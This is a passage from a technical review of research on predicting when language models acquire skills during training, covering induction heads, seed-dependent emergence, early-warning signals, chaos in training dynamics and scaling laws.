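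Induction heads are the standard example in language models. An attention head is a component that, at each position in a text, gives weights to earlier positions and copies information from them. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head finds the earlier "A" and raises the probability of "B". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each position, which token came before.

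According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads form in a narrow window of training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in their models. The models' use of earlier context improved sharply at the same time, with only a small bump in the overall loss. When the researchers built the previous-token step into the architecture, one-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and the jump came earlier in deeper models. We would expect this from the growth equations if supplying one of two weak parts removes much of the wait.

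### Random timing in the Pythia models

Baherwani and colleagues looked for similar jumps in ordinary pretraining. They used 50 training runs of Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Each test, such as the repeated list of numbers described earlier, was a single text with one correct next token. They counted a skill as present when the model's most likely prediction was the correct token.

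To locate the onset, they first tested the final checkpoint. If it passed, they tested one near the middle of the run, then one in the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. They recorded the onset as the midpoint between the first checkpoint that passed and the one before it, which is usually accurate to within 500 steps.

The search assumes that a model keeps a skill once it has learned it. Baherwani and colleagues checked that this held for their tests, but Howe found that a 70-million-parameter Pythia model partly lost its induction heads late in training.

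All ten models with 160 million parameters learned repetition, as did all ten with 410 million. On three other tests, onset also varied between seeds and came earlier on average in larger models. In these tests, models had to complete a word seen earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people received something. In each case the probability of the right token jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump. But using a single text makes the jump sharper. Different examples of the same task had different onsets within one run, so an average over many examples would rise more gradually.

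The researchers then tested whether the models had been failing because they lacked the right attention patterns. They took the first checkpoint that passed the test and recorded where each head attended while reading it. They then ran the preceding checkpoint on the same text, replaced one head's attention pattern with the later one, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. After repeating this for every head, they replaced the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together. This recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance, although the rest of the model was unchanged.

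The rest of the network was therefore nearly ready, and attention was the bottleneck. Repetition needed both a head that attended to the previous token and one that copied from the earlier list. This experiment identifies a cause but gives no forecast, because the attention patterns came from a model that already had the skill. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same text, so the recovery would probably be somewhat weaker on fresh examples.

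### Artificial tasks with a known answer

Nobody knows in advance which attention pattern a task in ordinary language needs, so Baherwani and colleagues built two tasks where the pattern is known. In the linear-map task, the model is given a row of 16 bits and predicts a second row. Each bit in the second row depends on whether the number of 1s among three particular bits in the first row is odd or even. The task thus consists of 16 parity problems like the ones Barak and colleagues studied.

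The total loss fell in steps, and each step happened when the model learned one of the new bits. At one drop, two heads went from attending almost evenly to the whole row to concentrating on the right positions. Runs with different seeds learned the bits in different orders and at different times.

In the cellular-automaton task, each cell in a row changes according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Each example uses one of 256 rules, which the model has to work out from the rows it has seen. The pattern it needs is simple but harder to find in longer rows. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. Longer rows produced longer plateaus, and with 512 cells no model made any progress in 10,000 steps.

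They then added a bonus to the attention scores at the correct positions, a method adapted from *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025). In the cellular-automaton task, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps regardless of row length. In a hard version of the linear-map task, where each new bit depended on eight others, ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but the model with the bonus finished in under 1,000. In the growth equations, adding the bonus corresponds to starting the run at a much larger m.

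Gopalani and Hu had already found that attention patterns improve during the plateau, before the loss drops. They also describe two signs of a plateau in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The model repeats the same tokens, and its internal states at different positions become nearly identical. Both signs also appear early in the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, another public model family. They indicate that a model is on a plateau, but not when it will leave.

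More attention heads made learning faster on both artificial tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently. This could help explain why larger models reach the onset earlier. But widening the networks trained on parities eventually stopped helping, which would not be expected if the searches were independent. All the language models in the study have fewer than a billion parameters, and the skills are elementary.

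### A skill with more regular timing

Induction heads keep to a much tighter schedule. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the number of updates U before they form with

U = K/(B^0.37·C^0.62)

B is the number of passages in a batch, C is the length of each passage in tokens, and K is a constant of about 574,000. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23 per cent, and doubling the passage length cuts it by about 35 per cent. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, and three seeds gave similar results in each of the six settings where the researchers tried them.

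They report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed onsets, but this is less impressive than it sounds. They measured both in tokens, so both contain the factor B·C, which alone would make them rise together across such different settings. A comparison over several orders of magnitude also hides moderate differences between runs, such as the 1.3-fold spread among Howe's thirty seeds.

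Even so, this contrasts with the repetition test, where size mattered and seeds differed widely. Howe's measurements agree with those of Aoyama and colleagues. Copying jumped between the same two checkpoints in all five sets of Pythia models that Howe examined, which ranged from 70 to 410 million parameters. Induction heads form very early and help with much ordinary text. Rarer or more complicated skills may get a weaker training signal from the data, which would give chance more time to affect when they emerge, but nobody has tested that explanation directly.

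### Warning signs inside the network

If m grows during the plateau, some internal measurement should change before the score does. Researchers have proposed many such measurements, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that nearly all the evidence for them is retrospective. Researchers typically study the finished mechanism, choose a measurement that reflects it, and then use the saved checkpoints to show that the measurement changed early.

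Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, updates a network on batch A and then batch B, repeats the updates from the same starting weights in reverse order, and measures the distance between the two results. A large distance means the loss surface has become strongly curved. Pandey (2026), in *Thermodynamic Weight Decay*, tracks the variance of the raw attention scores, by analogy with the heat capacity of a material near a change of state. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) tracks a ratio from a theory that treats the appearance of a new concept as a bifurcation, and tests the ratio on an image network whose training the researchers deliberately disturbed.

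| Work | Lead | When the researchers chose the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Howe | 825 to 1,125 steps, about 15 per cent of training | Before the test runs, from earlier research on the same skill |
| Xu | 90 to 97 per cent of the wait in slow runs | Rule taken from earlier runs on arithmetic |
| Pandey | Peak before grokking in all 10 seeds | Tracked during training, on one task |
| *Feature Lottery?* | About 8 epochs (passes through the data) for gradual changes | Thresholds set afterwards, one seed per condition |

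The longest leads help little in predicting when the jump will happen. In Xu's slowest runs, the warning comes in the first tenth of the wait. For one task, Xu fits the lead, the number of steps between the warning and the jump, as 0.149·T^1.18, where T is the step at which the network groks. For a run that groks at about step 115,000, the formula gives a lead of roughly 140,000 steps, which is longer than the run itself. One of the twelve runs that grokked on this task had no detectable warning, and Xu excludes it from the count of 11 successes out of 11.

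A warning signal is also of little use if it appears when no jump is coming. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applied the same curvature measure to arithmetic tasks and found that its size could be used only in retrospect to separate the tasks that grokked from those that didn't. Pandey's signal has a different weakness, since an observer can recognise a peak only after it has passed.

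Howe's test is the most careful of these. It gives a warning when any first-layer head's attention to the previous token exceeds 0.10, and this warning came much earlier than any based on the model's outward scores. A rule based on the training loss ranked the thirty seeds equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps. The models' slight early progress at the skill itself was almost unrelated to the timing of the jump (correlation −0.03).

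Howe then tested the rule on new runs without changing it. The onset fell inside the predicted interval in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. To measure false alarms, Howe trained ten models on text with no repetition, from which they could never learn the skill. The rule raised no alarm for any of them.

The alarm failed completely in a language where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, going off in all ten runs that could not learn the skill. Requiring some early progress on the skill as well removed these false alarms and gave a median lead time of 1,900 steps. A monitor that tracks only one component can therefore signal that a dangerous skill is coming when the component is developing for a harmless one.

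The lead also changes with the training recipe. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, but across 80 runs the alarm consistently came about 84 per cent of the way to the onset. A rule based on this proportion succeeded in all five runs of another blind test. Howe does not know why the proportion is so stable. The growth equations partly explain it, because halving the learning rate halves g or c, which stretches every part of the wait equally. But they predict a lead exactly twice as long, so something else must also be involved.

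### Singular learning theory and critical slowing down

Singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how networks learn, offers a more general signal that doesn't require knowing the mechanism. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, is low when many nearby settings of the weights give almost the same loss. The theory ranks solutions by their free energy, approximately

F = n·L + λ·ln(n)

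Here n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss. Lower values are better, so between two solutions with almost equal loss, the theory favours the one with the smaller λ.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) applies this to grokking, where the general solution has a lower coefficient λ than the memorised one. The paper adds that the optimisation process governs the transition. λ might therefore show that a better solution exists, but not when training will reach it.

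In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested whether the drop in free energy predicts how long a network takes to jump. Among the 168 of 500 small networks that grokked, the relation was in the expected direction but weak. In a second kind of network, the direction depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions. The calculation used λ from after the jump, so even a strong result would not have been a forecast.

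The theory may be more useful for finding changes that nobody was looking for. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) measured how the loss on different kinds of token responds to small changes in each attention head of a 3-million-parameter model. The measurements showed the induction mechanism forming and revealed a structure for counting spaces that earlier work on the same model had missed. The run was already complete, but a method like this might eventually reveal changes that lead to a skill that has no test.

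Ecologists and climate scientists use another general warning sign called critical slowing down, in which a stable system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) borrows ideas from the physics of critical points, but it measures correlations among weight updates and lines up the results with an already known grokking step.

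There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Critical slowing down occurs when a stable state gradually loses its stability, but under the growth equations the state near m = 0 is unstable from the first step, so there would be no approaching tipping point to detect. If noise pushes the network over a fixed barrier, its recovery from small disturbances need not slow down either.

### How far ahead a checkpoint could give warning

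The growth equations make it possible to apply the test from weather science to a checkpoint, although this is reasoning and not a measured result. Suppose that a forecaster can detect m only above some smallest value. With g = 0.01, c = 1 and m* = 0.5 as before, the longest possible warning is:

| Smallest m the forecaster can detect | Warning if growth is proportional to m | Warning if growth is proportional to m² |
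|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 161 steps | 8 steps |
| 0.01 | 391 steps | 98 steps |
| 0.001 | 621 steps | 998 steps |

A test score might correspond to the first row and a good internal measurement to the last. When growth is proportional to m, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds 230 steps of warning, as in weather forecasting, where errors grow exponentially. When growth is proportional to m², each tenfold improvement makes the warning about ten times longer. In both cases the limit is practical so far, and internal measurements help most on the plateaus that seem most hopeless from test scores alone.

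Random differences between batches eventually stop this improvement. Suppose that each batch adds a random kick of typical size σ to m, and that growth is proportional to m. The early kicks grow along with m, and their combined effect is the same as an error in the checkpoint's m of about

σ/√(2g)

If σ is 0.0005, this comes to 0.0035. Once m is smaller than that, the remaining batches matter more than anything the checkpoint contains. This limits useful warning to about 495 steps. Lowering the smallest detectable m from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 230 steps of warning, but lowering it further to 0.001 adds only about 104, and detecting even smaller values adds nothing.

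This limit is intrinsic for a forecaster who has the checkpoint but doesn't know the order of the remaining data. Larger batches would loosen it by reducing σ.

Evidence from simple networks is mixed on how much the noise matters. In the parity experiments, the starting weights largely determined when the jump began, so the noise must have been small compared with m0. But Ben Arous and colleagues point out that the random part of each step is larger than the useful part during the initial search. Their simulated runs followed almost the same path when they started at m = 0.5 but scattered widely from random guesses.

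With a large language model, the more immediate obstacle is knowing what to measure because, as Howe points out, most of the capabilities that worry developers have no known precursor.

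## Whether training amplifies small differences

Forecasting from a checkpoint is harder if training amplifies small differences, as the atmosphere does. A forecast that started from slightly wrong weights would then drift away from the real run. Researchers can test for this by training the same network twice with one tiny change between the runs.

### Changing a single weight

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, did this as follows:

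1. Choose the starting weights, either random or from a network that has already had some training.
2. Train the network to step t.
3. Copy it and add a small change to the weights of one copy.
4. Train both copies to the end on the same batches in the same order, using calculations that repeat exactly.
5. Compare the two finished networks.

When the researchers left out the change, the two copies finished training identical, so any difference at the end came from the change and how training affected it.

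Their main network was ResNet-20, a small image classifier, which they trained for 25,000 steps to sort photographs into ten classes. They compared the finished copies partly by the distance between their weights and partly by the loss barrier. To find the barrier, they blended the two sets of weights in different proportions and measured how much worse the blends performed than the originals:

B = max over α of [L(α·θ + (1 − α)·θ′) − α·L(θ) − (1 − α)·L(θ′)]

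Here θ and θ′ are the two sets of weights, L is the training loss, and α runs from 0 to 1. If both networks have a loss of 0.13 and the worst blend has a loss of 1.13, the barrier is 1. A barrier near zero means the networks lie in the same valley of the loss surface, and a high barrier means a ridge separates them.

Slightly changing one weight at the start was enough to produce a clear barrier, even though the change was well below the rounding differences that ordinary hardware introduces. If a forecaster uses the same seed and data order as the real run but chips that add numbers in a different order, the forecaster's run could therefore end up in a different valley.

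The effect fades quickly. Changes that produced large barriers at the start of training produced much smaller ones when made 0.5 per cent of the way through, at about step 125. Halfway through, only changes of about 10 per cent of the original scale of the weights had any effect. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start and using a wider, shallower network also made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the early sensitivity.

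On this evidence, a checkpoint from shortly after the start of training predicts where a run will finish much better than the starting weights do.

### Networks that have already learned something

Pretrained networks were far more stable. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a larger image classifier on one set of photographs and fine-tuned it on another. Changes of up to 1 per cent at the start of fine-tuning produced barriers of 0.01 or less.

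But more pretraining did not always help. The researchers also fine-tuned public checkpoints of the language model MultiBERT, taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five language tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. Longer pretraining could also make OLMo, a model with about a billion parameters, less stable when fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that long pretraining may fit the weights so closely to the pretraining text that they become brittle, but did not test this.

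### Looking for exponential growth

In the simplest kind of chaos, small differences grow exponentially. A short calculation shows how training could do this. Let η be the learning rate and h the curvature of the loss surface in some direction. In plain gradient descent, one step multiplies a small difference in that direction by

1 − η·h

With η = 0.1 and h = 5, the factor is 0.5, so the difference halves at each step. With h = −1, where the surface curves downwards, the factor is 1.1 and the difference grows by 10 per cent per step. With h = 25, the factor is −1.5, so the difference grows by 50 per cent and changes sign at every step. The difference would grow exponentially if the curvature stayed at either of the last two values, but the curvature changes as the weights move.

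Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. The size of the original change also made almost no difference to the curves, whereas in simple chaos a smaller change would follow the same course as a larger one but lag behind it by a fixed number of steps. They leave open what drives the growth they saw.

Other researchers have found that differences grow exponentially in smaller networks. They measure this growth with the Lyapunov exponent. It is the average growth rate g in the earlier formula for exponential error growth, where the error is the distance between the two sets of weights. The usual sign of chaos is an exponent that stays positive as the initial difference is made smaller.

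Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, trained a network with 83 parameters to identify three species of iris. They compared training runs whose starting weights each differed by at most 10^(−8). With a learning rate of 0.01, the distance between runs fluctuated irregularly and tended to grow over time, but not exponentially. With a learning rate of 1, it grew exponentially early in training from most starting points, with an average exponent of about 0.33. With a learning rate of 5, the loss jumped around and the network learned little.

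Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, trained a network with about 50,000 parameters to recognize handwritten digits. With a learning rate of 10, the difference between two runs with slightly different starting weights roughly doubled at each step (an exponent of about 0.68). This continued for about 30 steps, until the runs were about as far apart as they could get. At that rate, knowing the starting weights ten times more precisely would extend an accurate forecast of the weights by only 3.4 steps.

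The network learned fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, close to the point where almost every starting point began to show exponential growth. A developer who avoided sensitive learning rates might therefore have to accept slower training. But these experiments used the whole dataset at every step and unusually large, constant learning rates. The researchers leave small batches and changing learning rates to future work.

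### Why the results differ

The learning rate clearly matters, since the iris network showed exponential growth at a rate of 1 but not at 0.01. Kwok and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.1 and then reduced it steadily, which weakens growth in any direction where the surface curves downwards. Learning rates are hard to compare between networks, though, because the multiplier also depends on curvature. The networks also differed in depth, since the two Lyapunov studies above mainly used networks with one hidden layer, while ResNet-20 has about twenty layers.

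The method of measurement may explain much of the rest. A Lyapunov exponent describes the stretch of training in which growth looks most exponential, and Danovski and colleagues excluded the roughly 10 per cent of starting points without clear exponential growth before averaging. Kwok and colleagues instead followed whole runs. A 30-step burst of growth would take up about 0.1 per cent of a 25,000-step run and be easy to miss on their plots.

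Such a burst could also explain why the size of the original change hardly mattered. At an exponent of 0.68, a difference grows a thousandfold in about ten steps, so one that starts a thousand times smaller is only about ten steps behind. Growth that fast is less likely in ResNet-20, whose learning rate starts low, but a slower burst could have the same effect. To test this, researchers would need to record the distance at every early step for each size of change.

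### What researchers have proved about chaos in training

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) reviews about 200 papers and marks each link between language models and dynamical systems theory as proved in a simplified model, measured in trained networks, or conjectured. The proofs of chaos in training cover only minimal models with large learning rates.

A single weight u with the loss (u² − 1)²/4 shows how chaos can arise. The loss has two valleys, at u = 1 and u = −1, and the curvature h at the bottom of each is 2. Once the learning rate η exceeds 1, the factor 1 − η·h falls below −1 and the weight can no longer settle. As the learning rate rises further, the weight first alternates between two values, then cycles through four, then eight. At a learning rate of about 1.6, it moves chaotically and hops between the valleys.

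Farid lists early sensitivity to the random choice of batches as an effect that has been measured in real networks. The paper also includes a conjecture that some sudden spikes in training loss occur when oscillating weights push a network out of its valley in the loss landscape. Nothing on the list shows chaos in the pretraining of a full-sized language model.

Farid also trained a transformer with a single block, again using the whole dataset at every step. Near the end of training, the fastest-growing difference changed by a factor of between 0.9998 and 1.019 every two steps, which Farid describes as "neutral or weakly chaotic". Even at the top of that range, a difference takes about 245 steps to grow tenfold, compared with three or four in the digit network. The digit network was measured near the start of training, so part of the gap may be due to sensitivity fading as training proceeds.

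### When the boundary between outcomes is fractal

A forecast can also fail because the boundary between two outcomes has a complicated shape. If a forecaster knows a system's starting point to within a distance e, the outcome is uncertain when that point lies within e of the boundary. When the boundary is smooth, the share of starting points with uncertain outcomes is proportional to e, so measuring ten times more precisely cuts that share by 90 per cent.

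When the boundary is fractal, meaning jagged at every magnification, the uncertain share is proportional to e^q, where q is less than 1. *Strong-field gravitational lensing by black holes* (2019), which applies the idea to the paths of light, credits this measure to Grebogi and colleagues. The exponent q equals the dimension of the space minus the dimension of the boundary. In a plane, the boundary's dimension ranges from 1 for a smooth curve to nearly 2 for a very jagged one.

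| Dimension of the boundary in a plane | q | Uncertainty removed by measuring ten times more precisely | Extra precision needed to remove 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smooth) | 1 | 90% | 10 times |
| 1.17 | 0.83 | 85% | 16 times |
| 1.55 | 0.45 | 65% | 170 times |
| 1.90 | 0.10 | 21% | 10^10 times |
| 1.98 | 0.02 | 4.5% | 10^50 times |

*Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) makes the same point with q = 0.1. The uncertainty still falls towards zero as measurement improves, so in principle the limit is practical rather than intrinsic, but no instrument could provide the precision in the last two rows.

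Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, found boundaries like these in training. The experiments used very small networks and varied two training settings, such as the learning rates of two layers. Some combinations trained successfully, while others made the loss grow without limit. In every configuration tested, the boundary between these outcomes was fractal over more than ten orders of magnitude. According to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), the networks had 16 hidden neurons and 272 parameters, and the boundaries' fractal dimensions ranged from 1.17 to 1.98. The dimension was 1.55 in a case that used small batches.

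The trainability boundary can be fractal even without a complicated network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) shows that this can happen when a ripple added to a simple loss function is strong enough to create extra bumps.

Some evidence suggests that transformers behave similarly. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* reports fractal-like boundaries in the type of transformer used for language models. In one of Farid's three sets of runs, training failed at a learning rate of 1.68 but succeeded at 2.47. Farid tried only 56 learning rates per set, too few to measure a fractal dimension, and lists the question as open for transformers trained with the widely used optimizer Adam.

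This finding has limited bearing on capabilities. It concerns whether a run trains at all, and a developer can see when the loss diverges. The developer also knows the exact learning rate, so the uncertainty arises only when someone predicts the result of an untried setting from the results of nearby ones. A fractal boundary between runs that learn a dangerous skill and runs that don't would be much more serious, but these experiments did not test for one.

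### Different weights, similar skills

Two runs can end with very different weights and almost the same abilities. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned their larger image classifier, a change of 0.001 per cent at the start left the copies 39.4 units apart, and a change a thousand times larger left them 40.4 apart. The final distance barely depended on the size of the original change, yet the barrier was zero to two decimal places in both cases. In the iris network at the low learning rate, the weights drifted apart while the loss curves coincided.

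Part of the reason is that many weights have little influence on the loss, as Danovski and colleagues found when they switched off individual weights in a trained network. Distance is an especially poor guide in the fine-tuned language models, where Kwok and colleagues found that it had little or no correlation with the barrier.

Two networks can behave identically even when a high barrier separates them. For example, a network that multiplies its input by w1·w2 might be meant to return the input unchanged. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both do this perfectly, but the weights halfway between them, (0, 0), always return zero, which creates a barrier.

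Kwok and colleagues checked for a common version of this problem by reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other as closely as possible, but the barriers remained. The copies' internal representations of the images also differed more when the change was larger or came earlier. Averaging the outputs of two copies raised accuracy more when their representations were less similar, which suggests that those copies made different mistakes. Yet the changed ResNet-20 networks all finished with about 89 per cent accuracy. It could therefore be possible to predict a network's overall accuracy even when its answer to a particular question can't be predicted.

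Timing may be more sensitive to small differences than the final score is. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (June 2026) reduced each state of the digit network to a single number and found the same pattern of positive exponents. In one example, the runs stopped separating exponentially after 24 steps, and the ups and downs of their test accuracy stopped matching at around step 20. Across starting points, the two times were correlated (0.69). The researchers caution that runs with very different weights may still have almost identical accuracy curves.

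The growth equations for skills give some idea of how much this could matter for an onset, though what follows is inferred, not measured. In them, m is the match between the weights and a useful feature. If m grows in proportion to itself at a rate of 0.01 per step, changing its initial value by 0.01 per cent moves the onset by only a hundredth of a step. The effect could be much larger if training amplified the change elsewhere in the network and the amplified change altered m while m was still small.

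Even completely scrambling the early weights should change the outcome no more, on average, than restarting with a different seed. The spread of outcomes across seeds, such as the range of onsets in Howe's thirty models, therefore gives a rough upper limit on the effect of a small early difference. If some seeds never produce a skill, changing a single weight could determine whether the model learns it.

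## How random seeds decide which skills a model learns

Two training runs that differ only in their random seeds can produce one model that has a skill and another that lacks it. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*) trained small transformers from scratch hundreds of times on two tasks to measure how often this happens.

In the counting task, the model gets two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. In the addition task, it adds two long numbers and writes the answer backwards, with markers that show each digit's position. The counting models trained on examples up to length 30 and were tested at length 60, while the addition models trained on examples up to length 35 and were tested at length 40. To pass, a model needed a method that works on longer problems than any it had trained on. Zhao and colleagues used 250 seeds for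 counting and 200 for addition at each model size.

The smallest models all failed the longer addition problems. At many larger sizes, the scores were bimodal, with one high cluster and one low cluster. In the largest models, most runs were in the high cluster.

### How a gradual change produces a jump

Let P be the probability that a run at a given size learns the skill. Let s be the average score of the runs that learn it and f the average score of the runs that don't. Then

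mean score = P·s + (1 − P)·f

Suppose that a model scores about 90 if it learns a skill and about 5 if it doesn't, and that the chance of learning it is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at five successive model sizes. The mean score rises steadily, from 13.5 to 30.5, 47.5, 64.5 and 81.5. But if a developer trains only one model per size, each model scores near 5 or near 90. There is a 57 per cent chance that the five scores show a single jump, which could come between any two successive sizes, and a 41 per cent chance that the score drops at least once as size increases.

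When Zhao and colleagues plotted one run per model size on the counting task, some seeds gave a sudden jump and others a nearly straight line, even though the data and settings were the same. On addition, the most common score jumped at a particular size, while the mean changed more gradually. The share of runs scoring above 20 per cent also rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs, except between two layers and three.

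P can also fall as models grow. On counting, mean accuracy fell and then rose as network width increased, but the average among successful runs improved throughout. Mean accuracy fell at first because wider models were less likely to learn the skill.

Training only one model per size also makes it hard to tell two thresholds apart. The minimum capacity is the smallest size at which any run can learn the skill. For example, one-layer models counted almost perfectly at the training lengths, but none could count to length 60, however wide the network. The other threshold is the size at which most runs succeed, which was well above the minimum capacity. A jump in a single-seed curve could occur anywhere between the two, so it doesn't prove that smaller models can't learn the skill.

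All-or-nothing scoring, which creates some apparent jumps, does not explain these clusters. The researchers rescored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure, and the clusters remained. They were clearest when successes and failures were about equally common.

### Language models with a scrambled last layer

Pretraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took finished models from the public Qwen2.5 family, replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and trained the models further on mixtures of news text and MMLU exam questions. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model, they did this 80 times with each mixture.

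When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of the models scored close to zero. At 10 per cent, one cluster of models stayed near zero and another scored 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent, all 80 models scored around 25 per cent or better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level in all 80 runs with the 10 per cent mixture, but split into clusters when the share of MMLU was lower. The researchers had the resources for only 20 runs on each of those other mixtures.

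The clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers. The researchers checked them with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far results differ from the closest single-peaked distribution. For the smaller model at 10 per cent, a single-peaked distribution would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times. The training loss of 80 runs had a single, nearly symmetrical peak, so it did not show the split.

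This experiment is weaker evidence about capabilities than it appears. Guessing on MMLU gives 25 per cent, so a model that scores zero is failing to answer with one of the four letters. The clusters mainly separate models that learned the answer format from models that didn't. The larger model also trained for five passes through its data and the smaller one for two, so size may not fully explain why it did better. The 80 copies shared nearly all their starting weights, so they can't show how much 80 full pretraining runs would differ.

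A third experiment avoided the shortcut by training small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb to the front, so "The dog that can bark will sleep" becomes "Will the dog that can bark sleep?" A model might instead learn to move the first verb. The training questions fitted both rules. Most of the 80 six-layer models applied the correct rule to every test sentence, but some applied it to none. Both groups scored about 100 per cent on questions like those in training, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished them.

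Three-layer models formed a single cluster at around 70 per cent, so in this case the outcome depended more on the seed in the larger model. The mean score also jumped from near zero to about 80 per cent when sentences that favour the correct rule reached a tenth of the relevant training examples. P can therefore change abruptly, at least when developers change the data.

### Full pretraining runs with several seeds

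*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 50 Pythia runs, describes training as "largely stable". Accuracy on a group of multiple-choice tests was much the same for every seed, but the models often disagreed about individual questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models would agree on 25 per cent of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they gave the same answer to about 62 per cent.

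Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both training models with 410 million parameters. In these runs, training loss spiked and accuracy fell on several tests at once. Statistics such as the weights' overall size and spread looked unusual long before the scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues could predict the final scores from these statistics, but only with data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

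Averages can be stable even when results on particular skills form clusters. In the same 50 runs, some of the smaller models never learned repetition. Baherwani and colleagues present this as confirming the pattern Zhao and colleagues reported.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their starting weights. After 210 billion tokens, the models scored about 70 per cent on HellaSwag, with a standard deviation between seeds of roughly 0.1 points, and about 4 per cent on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

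All ten models still scored at chance on MMLU when training stopped. The researchers then trained a single 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its MMLU score jumped at around 800 billion tokens, both in accuracy and on a continuous measure. The ten runs therefore ended before the models had learned the skill that seemed most likely to differ between them.

Other experiments with models of this size have the same gap. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that scores on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points across three seeds at 3 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that changing the seed could move test scores by 2 to 4 points at 1.3 billion parameters. But every model did no better than guessing on even the simplest two-step reasoning, such as working out one person's birth year from the fact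 that it matches another's.

### What a forecaster can learn from the recipe

Suppose that a forecaster knows the training recipe and has worked out P exactly, but doesn't know the seed. The run will either learn the skill (1) or not (0). If the forecaster gives a probability q, the expected squared error is

P·(1 − q)² + (1 − P)·q² = P·(1 − P) + (q − P)²

Better theory and more experiments bring q closer to P, which shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. If P is 0.3, a forecaster who always predicts failure has an expected error of 0.30, and one who gives a 30 per cent chance of success has an expected error of 0.21. No forecast based on the recipe alone can do better than 0.21, so the limit is intrinsic for anyone who has only that information. The limit is highest at P = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero as P approaches 0 or 1.

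A forecaster who can inspect a checkpoint from partway through a run can predict its outcome better than one who knows only the overall success rate. Suppose that 30 per cent of runs succeed, and that an internal signal appears by the checkpoint in 90 per cent of the runs that will succeed and 10 per cent of those that will fail. A forecaster who sees the signal should raise the probability of success from 30 to 79 per cent, and one who doesn't should lower it to 5 per cent. Checking for the signal reduces the expected squared error from 0.21 to 0.08.

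In practice the forecaster also has to estimate P, and a few runs give a poor estimate. If ten runs all fail, P could still be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. Ruling out a P above 1 per cent would take about 300 failures in a row. Even that result would apply only to the size tested, and P usually rises with size.

### Why the loss stays predictable

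Pretraining loss can follow a smooth law even if each skill depends partly on chance, because the randomness can average out over many skills. Suppose that a model could learn 10,000 skills, each independently with probability 0.5. The number it learns has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 50. The share it learns will therefore be 50 per cent, give or take half a percentage point, even though the model has only an even chance of learning any particular skill.

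Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, show how discrete skills could produce the scaling law itself. They assume that a network either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most frequently useful skills first. If the skill ranked k helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)), then after learning n skills the model still has a removable loss proportional to

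the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k above n ≈ n^(−α)/α

If the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count, N, its reducible loss follows a scaling law, falling as N^(−α), even though the network learns each skill all at once.

In one experiment, researchers trained small networks on 500 parity problems, some much more common in the data than others. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped sharply, but the drops came at different times and the total loss fell smoothly.

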